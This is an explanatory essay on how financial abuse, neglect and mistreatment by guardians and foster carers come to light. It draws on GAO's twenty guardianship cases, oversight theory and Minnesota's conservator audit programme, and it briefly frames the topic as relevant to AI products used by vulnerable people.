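# How abuse in guardianship and foster care is detected, and what that implies for AI systems

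## Guardians, foster care and the ways abuse can be found

Guardianship is a legal arrangement in which a court authorises a person or organisation, the guardian, to make decisions for an adult whom the court has found unable to make them. In foster care, a public child welfare agency houses and looks after children whom a court has removed from their parents. Both arrangements are meant to protect people, but they also give someone legal power over a person who cannot easily object, and some guardians and carers abuse that power by stealing from, neglecting or hitting the people in their care. Several decades of cases show how courts and agencies discover this abuse. These cases are now also relevant to AI systems, because companies offer such systems to small children and to adults with dementia, who are as badly placed to complain about a product as about a guardian.

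### How an adult comes under a guardian

In the United States, state law governs guardianship, and the terms vary by state. According to the Department of Justice's public guide *Guardianship*, one model act uses "guardian" for someone who manages a person's care and "conservator" for someone who manages property, while California uses "conservator" for both and Louisiana uses "curator". Here, "guardian" covers all of them unless the difference matters. An adult who has a guardian is called a ward, though many laws now use "person under guardianship".

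A guardianship case begins with a petition, which in most states anyone may file, including a daughter, a hospital or a county agency. The person named in the petition has a right to notice, to a lawyer, to attend the hearing and question witnesses, and to appeal. The judge may send a visitor or investigator, and hears evidence that can include a written assessment of the person's capacity. The judge decides a legal question, which a diagnosis of dementia or intellectual disability does not settle. According to the Department of Justice's *Guardianship Overview*, a court may find that someone needs a guardian when no alternative, such as a power of attorney, is in place and the person or their money would otherwise face substantial harm. The usual standard of proof is "clear and convincing evidence", stricter than the more-likely-than-not test used in most civil suits.

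The order that follows can take away a person's right to choose where to live, consent to medical treatment, buy and sell property, sign a contract, marry, vote or file a lawsuit. A guardian of the person decides on the ward's home, treatment and visitors. A guardian of the property controls the money, the house and the debts. One guardian can hold both sets of powers. Under a full ("plenary") guardianship, the guardian makes virtually every decision, although recent law and practice favour limited orders that remove only the rights a ward cannot exercise. The guardian must put the ward's interests first, and the National Center on Elder Abuse describes the guardian's duty as one of trust, care and confidentiality.

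Most guardians are relatives or other people close to the ward. The rest are professionals, who generally take their fees from the ward's assets, or public guardians, whom courts appoint when nobody else will serve. A guardian may also be the ward's representative payee, the person a federal agency such as the Social Security Administration appoints to receive and spend someone's benefits. A guardianship usually lasts until the ward dies. *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) gives the best estimate of the number of open cases, 1.3 million, based on varying reports from selected states. Nobody has a national count of how many of those wards suffer abuse.

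### How a child comes into foster care

A child usually enters care after someone reports suspected abuse or neglect and the agency's investigator concludes that the home is unsafe. The agency then asks a juvenile or family court for custody. In an emergency, it can take the child first and seek a judge's approval shortly afterwards. If the judge agrees, the agency can decide whether the child lives with a foster family, with relatives or in a group home, and it arranges schooling and medical care. Parents generally keep some rights, such as visits and a say in court, unless a judge ends them.

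Detection works differently in foster care than in guardianship, where a court appoints the guardian and then monitors them. A child welfare agency chooses the foster home, often pays for it, and sends the caseworker who checks on it, so a caseworker who finds abuse has also found a failure by her own employer. A court oversees the case too, but it learns about the child's life mostly from the agency and the lawyers.

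### The checks on paper

The checks on guardians consist largely of documents. *When the Guardian is An Abuser* (Pogach and Wood, 2019) explains that all states have statutes requiring guardians to file accountings and reports on the ward's condition, annually or at some other interval, unless the court directs otherwise. A guardian of the property first files an inventory of everything the ward owns, then periodic accountings of income, spending and remaining assets. A guardian of the person files a report, usually once a year, on how the ward is doing.

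The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Reports; monitoring of guardianship* requires a guardian to report within thirty days of appointment and at least annually after that. The report covers the ward's mental, physical and social condition, every address where the ward has lived, the services the ward has received, a summary of the guardian's visits, and the guardian's opinion of whether the care is adequate. The Maine Legislature's *Guardian's report; monitoring of guardianship* sets out a similar list and adds any support the ward has had in making decisions. The model act of 2017 goes further by requiring guardians to file a plan for the ward's care and courts to have procedures for reviewing reports. The court must also name people with an interest in the ward's welfare, who then get notice of key changes and suspect actions.

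Nearly all of this paperwork comes from the guardian. A court can check later accountings against the inventory and ask why a house listed one year is missing the next. But the guardian wrote the inventory too, and a guardian who leaves a savings account off it never has to explain where the savings went.

Foster care relies more on people going to check on the child. Federal law (*42 USC 675*) calls for a court or administrative review of each child's status at least once every six months. The reviewers must determine whether the child is safe, whether the placement is still necessary and appropriate, how far everyone has complied with the case plan, and when the child might go home or move to adoption or legal guardianship. A separate permanency hearing deals with the child's long-term future. States must also set standards for how often caseworkers visit children in foster care and what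 a visit covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare* traces this requirement to laws of the 109th Congress (2005–2006). The Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency in charge, advised in 1985 that late reviews could put a state out of compliance with its plan for federal foster care money but would not affect the child's own eligibility.

For adults, court visitor programmes are a rough equivalent of the caseworker. They send someone to see how a ward is doing. Teaster and her co-authors found these programmes in only a few states and a number of localities.

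### Why the ward or the child so often cannot complain

Most protections against wrongdoing depend on the victim. A tenant whose landlord keeps the deposit knows about it, objects, and can go to court. A ward may be unable to do any of this. Someone with advanced dementia may not know that her savings are gone, and a two-year-old does not know that other households are different.

A ward who understands what is happening to her may still not be believed, because a court has already ruled that she cannot manage her own affairs. If she tells a police officer that her guardian is robbing her, the guardian can show the officer the court order, and suspicion of relatives is a well-known symptom of dementia. Foster children are also doubted, though less strongly, because adults know that many of them are angry and want to go home.

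A guardian who controls who visits the ward can turn everyone away. Pogach and Wood's checklist of signs of abuse includes isolating the ward and ignoring messages from friends and family. The ward may depend on the abuser for meals, medicine and the telephone she would need to make a complaint. A foster child may depend on the abuser in the same way, and also risks another move, perhaps away from a brother or sister.

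The law adds obstacles of its own. A ward who has lost the right to sign contracts and file lawsuits will struggle to hire a lawyer or sue. Only a handful of states have enacted laws that protect a person's rights after the court has made its finding, as AARP's *Adult Guardianship* points out; most state law concerns the fairness of the hearing beforehand. In a nursing home a ward can turn to the long-term care ombudsman, an official who investigates residents' complaints. But the Department of Justice's *Mistreatment and Abuse by Guardians and Other Fiduciaries* explains that the resident, or an appropriate representative, must consent before the ombudsman can investigate. For someone who cannot consent, the obvious representative is the guardian. (The word "appropriate" presumably leaves room to pass over a guardian who is the subject of the complaint.)

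Many wards can say clearly what is happening to them, and so can most teenagers in care. But the people at greatest risk are often the least able to report abuse, so a system that waits for them to report it will tend to miss the worst cases.

### Notice, report, be believed, act

Outside help ends abuse only if someone notices the abuse, someone reports it, the person who receives the report believes it enough to look into it, and an authority with the necessary power acts. Suppose Ruth is 86, has dementia and lives in a nursing home. Her nephew is her guardian, and he takes $1,200 a month from her account for himself.

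Ruth's bank statements go to the nephew's house, so she will not notice. The billing clerk at the home sees only that payments come late, as they do from many families. Even if the clerk connects the late payments with Ruth's worn-out shoes, she may not report it, because she does not know whom to call or because the nephew chose this home and can move Ruth to another. If she does call, she has only a hunch to set against the nephew's court order and his story about repairs to Ruth's roof. When a caseworker asks Ruth about him, she says he is a lovely boy. Even if the caseworker believes the clerk, her office may regard a ward as the court's business and send the judge a letter, which sits in the file until the next accounting is due, by which time the account is empty.

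The later failures in that story also happen in real cases. Pogach and Wood report, based on anecdotes because no data exist, that some offices of Adult Protective Services (the state agencies that investigate mistreatment of vulnerable adults) do not pursue cases where a guardian is in place. They add that judges, police and prosecutors too often see theft by a guardian as a private matter, particularly when the guardian is a relative, and that many courts have no established way to refer a victim to a prosecutor. A court that does act can freeze accounts, order an audit, and remove the guardian. Getting the money back is harder. In many cases, according to the Department of Justice, it can only be recovered from a bond that the guardian took out on appointment, and courts do not always require one.

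Separating the steps also determines what gets credit for detecting the abuse. The first alarm is the earliest report or discovery that leads to an investigation that confirms the abuse. If the clerk's call leads to such an investigation, her call is the first alarm, even if a court-appointed accountant later provides all the proof. If she doesn't report her concerns and a court auditor notices the withdrawals in the spring, the credit goes to routine review.

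### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have studied a version of this problem in the US Congress, which gives power to agencies and then has to monitor them. In a 1984 article, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named the two basic methods. In police-patrol oversight, legislators spend their own time and money finding out what an agency does. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for people who know about the agency to come to them. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes the everyday meaning of "fire-alarm oversight" as oversight that begins when something goes really wrong, usually with headlines.

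McCubbins and Schwartz argued that critics were wrong to infer from how little Congress patrolled that it had lost control. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994) summarises the reasoning: interest groups and constituents will report misbehaviour, the prospect of such reports deters some of it, and Congress can make reporting easier for the groups it wants to help. Patrols are expensive, and *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) adds that direct monitoring uses up the time that delegation was meant to save. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) describes an alarm as free or nearly free to the boss. Alarms appeal to a court with hundreds of wards because the judge has no work to do until a complaint arrives, such as a letter from a ward's niece.

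The argument depends on somebody pulling the alarm, and Hall and Miler (2008), restating it, write that disaffected interests will "invariably" do so. This is a fair assumption for the groups that deal with Congress, because a trade association knows when a rule is costing its members money, and it has lawyers. Bawn observes that fire alarms are by definition groups affected by the agency's decisions. In guardianship the person most affected is the ward, but the alarm has to come from a bystander, such as a niece, a billing clerk or a bank teller, who knows less than the victim of a bad regulation would and may have no stake. There may be no such bystander. Pogach and Wood count the absence of local family and friends among the circumstances that make abuse more likely, and wards in that position also have fewer people who could report it.

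Bystanders can also be wrong, or lying. Lupia and McCubbins think the overseer should consider the informant's motives, and trust a report more when the informant gives something up to make it, when lying carries a penalty, or when the informant is known to want what the overseer wants. A care worker who risks her job by reporting meets the first condition. A brother who wanted to be guardian himself, and stands to inherit, may meet none of them and still be right. Cameron and Gordon describe two distortions that readily apply here too. People complain when an official treats them too harshly but not when he is too generous, so a relative who shares in the stolen money will not report the theft. And overseers stop listening to an informant who raises the alarm too often. In their own subject, elections, they conclude that the most valuable alarms work only if the audience can verify them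 with almost no effort. A bank statement is far easier to verify than the cause of a bruise with two possible explanations.

Lupia and McCubbins class an official's own report as a fire alarm, because the overseer still relies on what an informed party chooses to reveal. On that view, a guardian's accounting is also a fire alarm, even though it is filed on a yearly schedule and so resembles a patrol. A clerk who reads the accounting would be patrolling only if they also got the statements directly from the bank. If accountings turn out to catch little, that will be much weaker evidence against sending inspectors to look than it would be if accountings were patrols.

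### The claim, and what would count against it

If outsiders such as relatives, staff, journalists and banks find more abuse in guardianship and foster care than routine court review does, they should be the first to raise the alarm in considerably more confirmed cases than judges, clerks or auditors doing scheduled reviews. The claim would be refuted if scheduled review came first about as often, or if audits of files that nobody had complained about regularly found theft, because outsiders would have missed those cases entirely. If most outside reports proved unfounded when investigated, they would be an unreliable sign of abuse, whatever share of the confirmed cases they accounted for.

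Counts of who first raised the alarm can understate how well scheduled court review works. Cases become known largely through the press and prosecutions, which favours those that relatives took to reporters, while a court that catches a false accounting and quietly orders repayment may leave no public record. Scheduled review may also deter some guardians from stealing, and the counts can't include thefts that never happened. A court that has nobody to read its accountings will find nothing in them, so a low count there reflects the staffing as much as the method.

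## Twenty American guardianship cases and who raised the alarm

In *Guardianships* (2010), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, examined twenty closed cases in which guardians had robbed, neglected or otherwise failed their wards. The guardians improperly took $5.4 million from 158 people while courts in 15 states and the District of Columbia were supposed to be supervising them. GAO was mainly looking for failures in screening and supervision. For most of the twenty cases, the report doesn't mention how the abuse came to light, and for the rest it does so only in passing.

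### How GAO chose the cases

GAO's investigators searched legal databases and asked state investigators, lawyers and advocacy groups for leads. A case qualified if it had ended in a criminal conviction or a finding of civil or administrative liability within the previous 15 years and at least one victim was 50 or older. Among these, GAO favoured cases involving professional guardians, agencies with many wards, or relatives who had taken a lot of money or behaved egregiously. It also considered the location, the number of victims and whether the guardian had misused federal benefits. The investigators then read court files, police reports and financial records, and interviewed officials and, where possible, victims and their families.

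GAO picked the cases by hand and warns that the results cannot be generalised to all guardians. It could hardly have drawn a random sample, because it found no organisation that tracked guardianships or allegations against guardians. Many courts it had surveyed earlier did not know how many guardianships they were responsible for. GAO also collected hundreds of allegations from 45 states and the District of Columbia, dating from 1990 to 2010, but it had not verified them and said they did not show that abuse was widespread.

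The national figures were still missing six years later. For *Elder Abuse* (2016), GAO asked court officials in six states how many older adults had guardians and how many of those guardians had abused them, and none could give reliable numbers. In *Elder Abuse*, Kathryn Larin, the GAO director in charge, gave a Senate committee one reason: courts often record such cases as assault, battery or theft, so finding them all would mean reading through a large volume of files by hand. In a recorded interview, GAO's *Elder Abuse by Guardians* (2016), she added that some states could count their guardians or their abuse cases but did not sort either by the ward's age. The Department of Health and Human Services was then planning a national database of Adult Protective Services cases that could in principle identify those involving a guardian.

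### Who noticed first

Sorted by the person or body that first noticed the abuse, the twenty cases fall out as follows.

| Who first noticed | Cases | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Someone the court had appointed to look | 3 | Alaska agency; Washington guardian (for one of two wards); Washington agency |
| A court, with no account of what led it to look | 2 | District of Columbia attorney; Arizona niece who took $235,561 |
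| Relatives (probably) | 1 | Colorado accountant |
| Chance witnesses | 1 | Kansas social worker |
| Someone unnamed, who tipped off the police | 1 | Missouri taxi driver |
| The guardian, about her own lawyer | 1 | Alabama guardian |
| Not stated | 11 | California public guardian's office; Iowa accountant; two New York attorneys; Connecticut attorney; two Oklahoma attorneys; North Carolina attorney; Texas son; New Hampshire son; Arizona niece who took more than $150,000 |

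Eleven of the twenty cases are in the last row. Courts or their appointees raised the alarm in five of the other nine, and outsiders did in at most three. If outsiders find most abuse, one would expect the reverse.

I wouldn't put much weight on five against three, though, and the five are less clear than they look. GAO does not describe a judge or clerk catching any of the five guardians by reading an accounting when it fell due. In three of the cases, the court sent somebody to investigate, possibly because a relative had complained. In the District of Columbia case, an attorney's secretary forged cheques on the accounts of two wards. GAO writes in one place that the court "discovered" this and in another that somebody alerted the court. Later secretaries had already noticed that something was wrong with the account, but the attorney thought them incompetent and fired them one after another.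 If one of them then called the court, it was staff who raised the alarm.

Court administrators see the complaints that reach them, so they can better estimate how often abuse is first reported through each route. The individual cases are more useful for showing where a report stalls.

### Kansas: children on a school bus

In Newton, Kansas, a clinical social worker and his wife, a nurse, ran an unlicensed group home for adults with serious mental illness. He was the residents' therapist and landlord, and he was also one woman's guardian, conservator and representative payee. The couple forced residents into sexual acts and naked farm work and billed Medicare $216,906 for "therapy". The University Daily Kansan reported that they had incorporated the business in 1980 and that their crimes dated back to 1984.

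Children on a school bus saw residents working naked on the couple's farm. Anabaptist World's *A Very Private Residence* dates the sighting to November 1999. According to GAO, the sighting led local authorities and federal health inspectors to investigate. The judge who sentenced the wife said he was firmly convinced that without the children the home "would be in business today".

But other people had complained long before the children saw anything. The Disability Rights Center of Kansas' *Abuse, Neglect and Exploitation* says the state received more than 12 reports of abuse and neglect, four of them from former residents or their families. The Kansas Attorney General's *Abuse, Neglect & Exploitation Unit Annual Report* (2022) acknowledges that residents complained over a period of years and that the state never responded adequately. Neither report settles whether officials disbelieved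 the residents or believed them but lacked the power to act. The centre's account is closer to the second, since it says state agencies knew of the abuse for over 20 years and could not get anyone out.

The home stayed open for almost five years after the sighting. The husband lost his social work licence in 2001 and the wife her nursing licence in early 2004. In May 2004 the Disability Rights Center, which has authority under federal law to investigate abuse of disabled people, helped the husband's ward leave. She became the prosecutors' first witness outside the couple's control, and FBI agents arrested them that October. A federal court later sentenced the husband to 30 years in prison and the wife to 15.

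Both the centre and the Attorney General credit the centre's access to the home and don't mention the sighting from the school bus, though the centre is describing its own work. The two accounts are compatible. The sighting gave investigators an incident, and CBS News' *Kansas Couple Accused Of Slavery* reported that the original federal charge concerned events at the farm in 1999. The centre's access gave them someone who could testify.

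Kansas is an awkward case for the claim about outsiders. The county court that appointed the guardian did not detect the abuse, and a federal court later established that he had filed none of the accountings he owed the county court. But some relatives reported the abuse, and they did not manage to end it either.

### Missouri: a tip to a detective

A Kansas City taxi driver with a conviction for armed robbery got to know a retired antiques dealer by driving him to restaurants and the bank. After the dealer fell and hit his head in 2003, the driver introduced himself to the nursing home's managers as the dealer's caretaker. He became the dealer's guardian, conservator, beneficiary and, with a bank, co-trustee through a series of signed documents. The federal prosecutor thought many of the signatures did not look like the dealer's.

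In 2004 the driver moved the dealer out of the home and into the driver's own house. About a year later someone told a police detective that the driver was exploiting the old man. The detective and her colleagues visited and found the dealer, who had Alzheimer's disease, bedridden in a filthy basement, dehydrated and confused, with no telephone or water. He died 12 days later, aged 87. The driver had embezzled more than $640,000 and spent some of it on a Hummer and cheques to exotic dancers. A court sentenced him to eight years in prison and ordered him to repay $640,820, but he had paid nothing by February 2010.

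GAO doesn't identify the person who gave the tip, who could have been an old friend, a neighbour or someone at the bank. Each would belong on a different row of the table. Officials told GAO that no probate hearing had taken place because the dealer appeared to consent to the changes. Without a hearing, there may have been no court file to review.

### Alaska: a court visitor reads the bills

A Navy veteran with schizophrenia inherited about $92,000 in 1992, and a court appointed a private agency to look after it. By 1995 the money was gone. In late 1996 the court moved him to a second firm, started by people who had worked at the first. A month later a court official ordered a court visitor to examine the first agency's spending.

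The Alaska Supreme Court's decision in *Conservatorship Estate of K.H. v. Continental Insurance Co.* (2003) records her findings. The agency had paid another organisation $80 an hour for services such as teaching the veteran to do his laundry, when the proper rate was $5. It had also paid itself $27,437 under the heading "other". The visitor called some of the fees "unheard of" and suggested that a lawyer try to recover the money.

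Of the twenty cases, this is the best example of a court finding abuse through its own inquiry. The veteran had no wife or children and could not remember the names of his remaining relatives, so a system that relied on family would probably have missed the abuse. The reason for the inquiry is unknown. Alaska requires a visitor to review each guardianship every three years, but in this order the court asked specifically about past spending, which suggests that someone was already suspicious.

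The court believed its visitor and in July 1997 brought in the state's Office of Public Advocacy, which became the veteran's guardian and sued both firms in 1999. The first agency argued that the suit came too late because the visitor's report had started a six-month deadline. The trial judge dismissed the claims, but the supreme court revived them in 2003, holding that only a full accounting from the guardian could start the six-month period. A lawyer for the veteran eventually settled with the agency's bankruptcy trustee for $42,500, less than half the inheritance.

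The agency had kept its other wards. When it went bankrupt in 2002, the trustee estimated that its officers had stolen, overbilled or mismanaged $454,416 of those wards' money between about 1998 and 2002, after the visitor filed her report. The court had believed her and acted in that one case, but nobody seems to have asked whether the agency was charging its other wards in the same way. Two years after the bankruptcy, private guardians in Alaska still had no state regulator, according to a bill file of the Alaska Legislature (2004).

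### Colorado: relatives turned away

The Colorado ward was 101 years old and had Alzheimer's disease. Her conservator, an accountant, stole $2 million. He moved about half of it through his company and bought an athletic club, and he lent most of the rest to family and friends. Her niece told GAO that relatives had to mortgage the ward's house to pay her bills.

For three years the accountant filed none of the interim reports that would have disclosed his fees to the court. The court's examiners were responsible for checking, but they didn't ask about the missing reports. They told the family that they didn't have the time or knowledge to deal with the case. The family had presumably asked them to, although GAO doesn't say so outright. It also doesn't say who eventually got an investigation started. By July 2005 the case had reached a conviction or plea. The accountant was sentenced to 12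 years in prison, and by June 2010 he had repaid $4,366 of the more than $2.5 million he owed.

Relatives seem to have noticed a theft that the court's reviewers had missed, but they needed those reviewers to act on it. A court that cannot afford to read accountings may also be unable to follow up on a relative's complaint.

### What the courts missed and what they caught

GAO concluded that courts had failed to oversee the guardian in 12 of the 20 cases. Some of these failures would have been easy to avoid. One Oklahoma attorney served as conservator for ten years without filing a single annual accounting, which a clerk could have noticed by tracking due dates. In Arizona, a niece spent her aunt's money on loans and gifts to her own children, and the court could have discovered this by reading the two annual accountings in which her lawyer reported the payments.

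The North Carolina case was harder to detect. An attorney there took $332,730 from a veteran over 14 years and filed false accountings. According to the federal indictment, he certified a bank balance of $356,142 when the account held $21,792. A clerk could have read that accounting carefully and found nothing wrong, because the real balance was in the bank's records. The Department of Veterans Affairs had twice cut off the attorney's payments because he had not filed accountings, but it reinstated him when he sent them in. It did not tell the local court about the problem.

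In California, two employees of a county public guardian's office stole from 20 wards. The office was several years late with some accountings, and a court official told the prosecutor that the court had too few staff to review them or keep track of all its cases. Nobody has said publicly how the thefts first came to light. NASGA's *Public Guardian Employee Sentenced* (2009), a news story on the blog of a group that campaigns against guardian abuse, appears to describe the same case. It traces the arrest to a 2005 investigation of the office but not to any person or complaint.

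Courts and their appointees caught some guardians. In Washington, a court-appointed attorney found that a professional guardian had not visited one ward for eight months. Another appointee in the same state found that an agency had not told the court about the deaths of seven of its wards, one of which went unreported for two years. GAO describes no theft in that case. A New York judge refused an attorney $27,000 in further fees because the attorney had already "collected nearly every conceivable fee" from a 92-year-old woman. In New Hampshire, a son asked for permission to move his father to American Samoa and borrow $90,000 from him. The court refused, and later removed the son as guardian.

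The Texas county court also tried to remove a son who had not repaid money he took from his father, but another court dismissed the motion because nobody had pursued it. A federal court sent the son to prison in 2008, and two years later he was still formally his father's guardian.

The New York, New Hampshire and Texas cases stay in the "not stated" row because GAO doesn't say who first found the misconduct. If courts found it first in all three, their total would rise from five to eight of the twenty. That would be a respectable record for court scrutiny, but still not for the scheduled reading of accountings. Several of these discoveries also came very late. By the time of discovery, the Alaskan veteran's inheritance had been gone for over a year, and one of the two wards in the District of Columbia was dead.

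### The eight cases of 2016

Larin describes eight more cases in her testimony, but she says who noticed the abuse first in only one. GAO found seven of the cases by searching public records and heard of the eighth in an interview. All eight involved financial exploitation, and two also involved neglect. In the case where she says who noticed first, a Virginia lawyer serving as guardian discovered that his legal assistant was writing fraudulent cheques on a ward's accounts to pay for drugs. Because of his personal relationship with her, he left her access in place and tried to hide the scale of the thefts from the police. She took more than $100,000. He pleaded guilty to concealing a felony and gave up his law licence.

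He kept the discovery to himself, so it doesn't count as a first alarm here. Larin doesn't say whether someone else alerted the authorities or they found out for themselves, so the first alarm is unknown in all eight.

In the Virginia case, as in the earlier cases from Alabama and the District of Columbia, the thief worked for the guardian. The Alabama guardian gave her lawyer about $53,000 of the ward's money to deposit, never asked to see a bank statement, and learned after the lawyer died that he had spent it. A court that relies on a guardian to watch the people who work for her has no protection if she is careless or fond of them.

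### Why detected cases cannot show what went undetected

The list includes only cases that were detected. Even if every blank in the table were filled in and relatives turned out to have raised the alarm almost every time, that would not show that wards with no family are seldom abused, or that a court can deal with the problem just by listening to families.

An example with invented numbers shows how far off the conclusion could be. Of 1,000 abused wards, 600 have relatives involved in their lives, and each of those 600 has a 20% chance of having the abuse detected. The other 400 have no relatives involved, and each has a 2% chance.

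| Invented figures | Relatives involved | No relatives involved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abused wards | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 2% | |
| Detected | 120 | 8 | 128 |
| Undetected | 480 | 392 | 872 |

Of the 128 detected cases, 120 (94%) involve relatives. Of the 872 undetected victims, 392 (45%) have no relatives involved, so anyone studying only the detected cases would wrongly think that such abuse was rare. If the courts made it easier for families to complain, and the detection rate for cases involving relatives doubled to 40%, they would find another 120 victims but none of those 392.

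The same 94% could also come from a different population. Suppose that 938 of the 1,000 wards had relatives involved and 62 did not, and that everyone had the same 12.8% chance of detection. The list would again contain about 120 cases with relatives and 8 without, but only 54 of the undetected victims, about 6%, would have no relatives. A researcher can't tell from the detected cases alone which population they came from. She would need evidence that doesn't depend on someone raising an alarm, such as an audit of randomly chosen files or a survey of possible victims themselves.

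GAO's selection method filtered the cases further. A case had to end in a finding of guilt or liability, which excluded reported abuse that nobody could prove. GAO also took leads from advocacy groups, which presumably hear more from angry relatives than from wards who have no relatives. It preferred cases with large losses, so a guardian who took $50 a month from a poor woman was unlikely to be included.

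The wards in the California case had come to the public guardian because they had no family able or willing to look after them. Prosecutors identified 20 victims. The office had hundreds of other clients, and nobody audited their accounts to see whether the same employees had stolen from them too.

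## What courts find when they review and audit guardians

Court staff see both complaints about guardians and guardians' filings, so they can compare the two better than GAO could. When researchers asked them in 2022 how they learn of abuse, they mostly cited the filings. This is direct evidence against the claim that outsiders find more abuse than reviews of filings do, and Minnesota's audits of guardians' accounts add some numbers.

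### What court staff told researchers

*Scan of the Guardianship Abuse and Fraud Data Landscape* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) describes 20 interviews covering 16 states, held between January and April 2022 for the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice. In 18 of the interviews, the researchers spoke to staff of state court administrative offices. The staff said that courts learn of possible abuse mainly through guardians' reports and accountings, and also through complaints, Adult Protective Services, and visitors whom the court sends to see the ward.

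One interviewee disagreed, calling reports from loved ones "frankly the best way to catch it" because much of what guardians do wrong is very hard to see in an annual report or accounting. A survey the same researchers ran later in 2022 gives this some support. When they asked which information matters most to a local court trying to detect and deal with abuse, the most common first choice was whether anyone had complained about the guardian. Only 34 of the more than 200 people who received the survey answered any of it.

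Both statements can be true. Nearly every guardian has to file something every year, while few attract a complaint, so a weak check on all of them may raise more suspicions than a strong signal about a few. The courts don't have the counts to settle the question. Of the 17 survey respondents who said what their state could count, five said it could count red flags raised on accountings, three said complaints, and two said prosecutions of guardians. "Primary" is therefore the impression of officials who help run the system they are describing. They were also talking about possible abuse, which is a looser standard than counting only first alarms that an investigation later confirmed.

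### From the bank statement to the judge

Courts differ widely in how they review guardians. Teaster and her colleagues heard that some states used trained financial examiners, that another used probate clerks with very little training, and that in some counties the reviewer might be a judge's secretary. Practice used to vary within Minnesota too. Boyko, in *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, recalls that some county staff there verified receipts while others checked the totals with an adding machine. She manages the Conservator Account Auditing Program, which the state's courts set up after a professional conservator exploited clients in three counties. One county had removed the conservator from its cases without knowing about those in the other two, where the thefts continued. Prosecutors eventually charged the conservator with stealing from ten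 people.

In Minnesota a conservator handles a ward's money and a guardian makes the personal decisions. The audit programme covers conservators only.

An audit starts when the conservator enters the year's income, spending and debts in an online system. Software then checks the accounting for red flags, both as a whole and line by line. In the two states in the interview study with electronic filing and tracking, the system automatically flags an accounting if, for example, the guardian has made gifts, spent more than came in, or left out a house that appears in another database. One interviewee's state had about 33 flags for financial abuse. Reviewers elsewhere look for warning signs by eye, such as a report that is nearly identical to last year's. A flag is only a reason to look further, and it depends on honest and competent data entry. Conservators sometimes choose the wrong category,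 and an interviewee from a state with an advanced system complained of being "at the mercy of what the conservator enters".

An auditor then compares the accounting with bank statements, cancelled cheques, invoices, receipts and tax returns, and checks whether the spending suits the ward's way of life. The Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Tips to Prepare for a Conservator Account Audit* calls for conservators who have charged fees to provide statements showing dates, the hourly rate, the tasks and the hours spent on each. An audit takes eight hours on average, but it can take one hour if the accounting is tidy and more than 40 if it is complicated.

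Ruth's nephew, in the earlier example, could enter $14,400 for roof repairs and his accounting would balance. An auditor would see twelve cash withdrawals of $1,200 on the bank statements and ask for the roofer's invoice. The nephew might forge one. Boyko's auditors have found invoices that conservators made up, including one for a prepaid burial account that did not exist.

Minnesota's auditors still rely on the conservator to provide the bank statements. An interviewee from a local programme in another state told Teaster and her colleagues that her programme gets information from financial institutions and compares it with the conservator's filings. This makes the programme a form of police-patrol oversight, in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense.

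The auditor files a report with the court and gives the accounting a rating from 1 to 4. The local judge decides whether the report needs a hearing, according to the National Center for State Courts' *The need for court reform*. At the hearing the judge can demand more documents or an amended accounting, order the conservator to repay money, remove the conservator, or refer the case to the county attorney for criminal investigation. If a conservator with several wards has a bad audit, the programme can sample the other wards' accounts too. Nobody seems to have done this in the Alaskan case.

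### What Minnesota's auditors found

Boyko gave the Senate committee the ratings for January to October 2016.

| Level | What the auditor found | Share of audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No issues | 17% |
| 2 | Minor errors, such as expenses in the wrong category, with no concern about loss | 48% |
| 3 | Several accounting problems, such as missing income, with no concern about loss or misuse | 23% |
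| 4 | Concern about loss, loans from the ward, spending that was unapproved or not in the ward's interest, or the ward's money mixed with the conservator's | 12% |

Most conservators had made mistakes, mostly in bookkeeping. The Minnesota Judicial Branch has reported that nearly 14% of audits raised level 4 concerns.

Some of the level 4 spending is hard to explain innocently. One elderly man's money had apparently gone to nail salons and women's clothes while he was in a nursing home. Another ward in a nursing home had bought a Ford F-150 pickup with expensive accessories despite having no driving licence. The Star Tribune described a couple who paid for a truck for their alpaca ranch out of the funds of their son, who has cerebral palsy, and explained that he liked spending time with the animals. A judge ordered them to repay $21,991 and post a $200,000 bond. In another county, auditors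 questioned a woman who controlled her husband's accounts about $35,000 in cash withdrawals, many at a casino. That case was still pending when the newspaper described it.

Some conservators gave money back as soon as they received the audit letter, before any judge was involved. Auditors also worked with federal investigators on cases involving Social Security and veterans' benefits. Boyko gives the example of a professional conservator whom prosecutors charged with stealing more than $120,000 from several people, but she does not say who first suspected the theft.

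The claim about outsiders would be weakened if audits of files that nobody had complained about regularly found theft, and Minnesota comes close to that. In 2016 the programme audited every first annual accounting with a balance above $3,000, whether or not anyone was worried, and about one audit in eight ended at level 4. Each audit took eight hours, so each level 4 finding took roughly 67 hours of an auditor's time. The audits reach wards with no family as readily as wards with children. They also come early, whereas the North Carolina attorney in GAO's report stole for 14 years.

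But level 4 is a rating of concern that covers both outright theft and a loan to a daughter that a judge might have approved if asked. The 12% presumably includes some accounts that local staff referred because something already looked wrong, so it does not come only from files without complaints. The poorest wards also get less attention. The Minnesota Judicial Branch now describes a system that audits all first accountings but later audits only those above $10,000 at regular intervals, plus any that someone refers. A lighter review programme covers the years between audits.

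Audits may matter most when the guardian is a relative. Some people interviewed for a companion paper, *Scan of the Legal, Policy, and Practice Context and Considerations* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023), said that family guardians were involved in most of the potential fraud that investigators looked into. Most guardians are relatives, so this doesn't show that relatives steal more often than professionals. But it does mean that the person under suspicion is often the relative who would have been best placed to complain about a guardian from outside the family.

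### When the only witness is the guardian

Minnesota has no comparable audit for guardians who make personal decisions. Each year, the guardian files a "personal well-being report" on the ward. Court staff check that the report is complete and pass it to a judge if it contains an area of concern, such as the guardian seeing the ward less than once a month or the ward receiving no medical care all year. To evaluate this system, the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor read 260 of these reports from 62 cases, interviewed wards and guardians, and surveyed judges (*Guardianship of Adults*, 2025).

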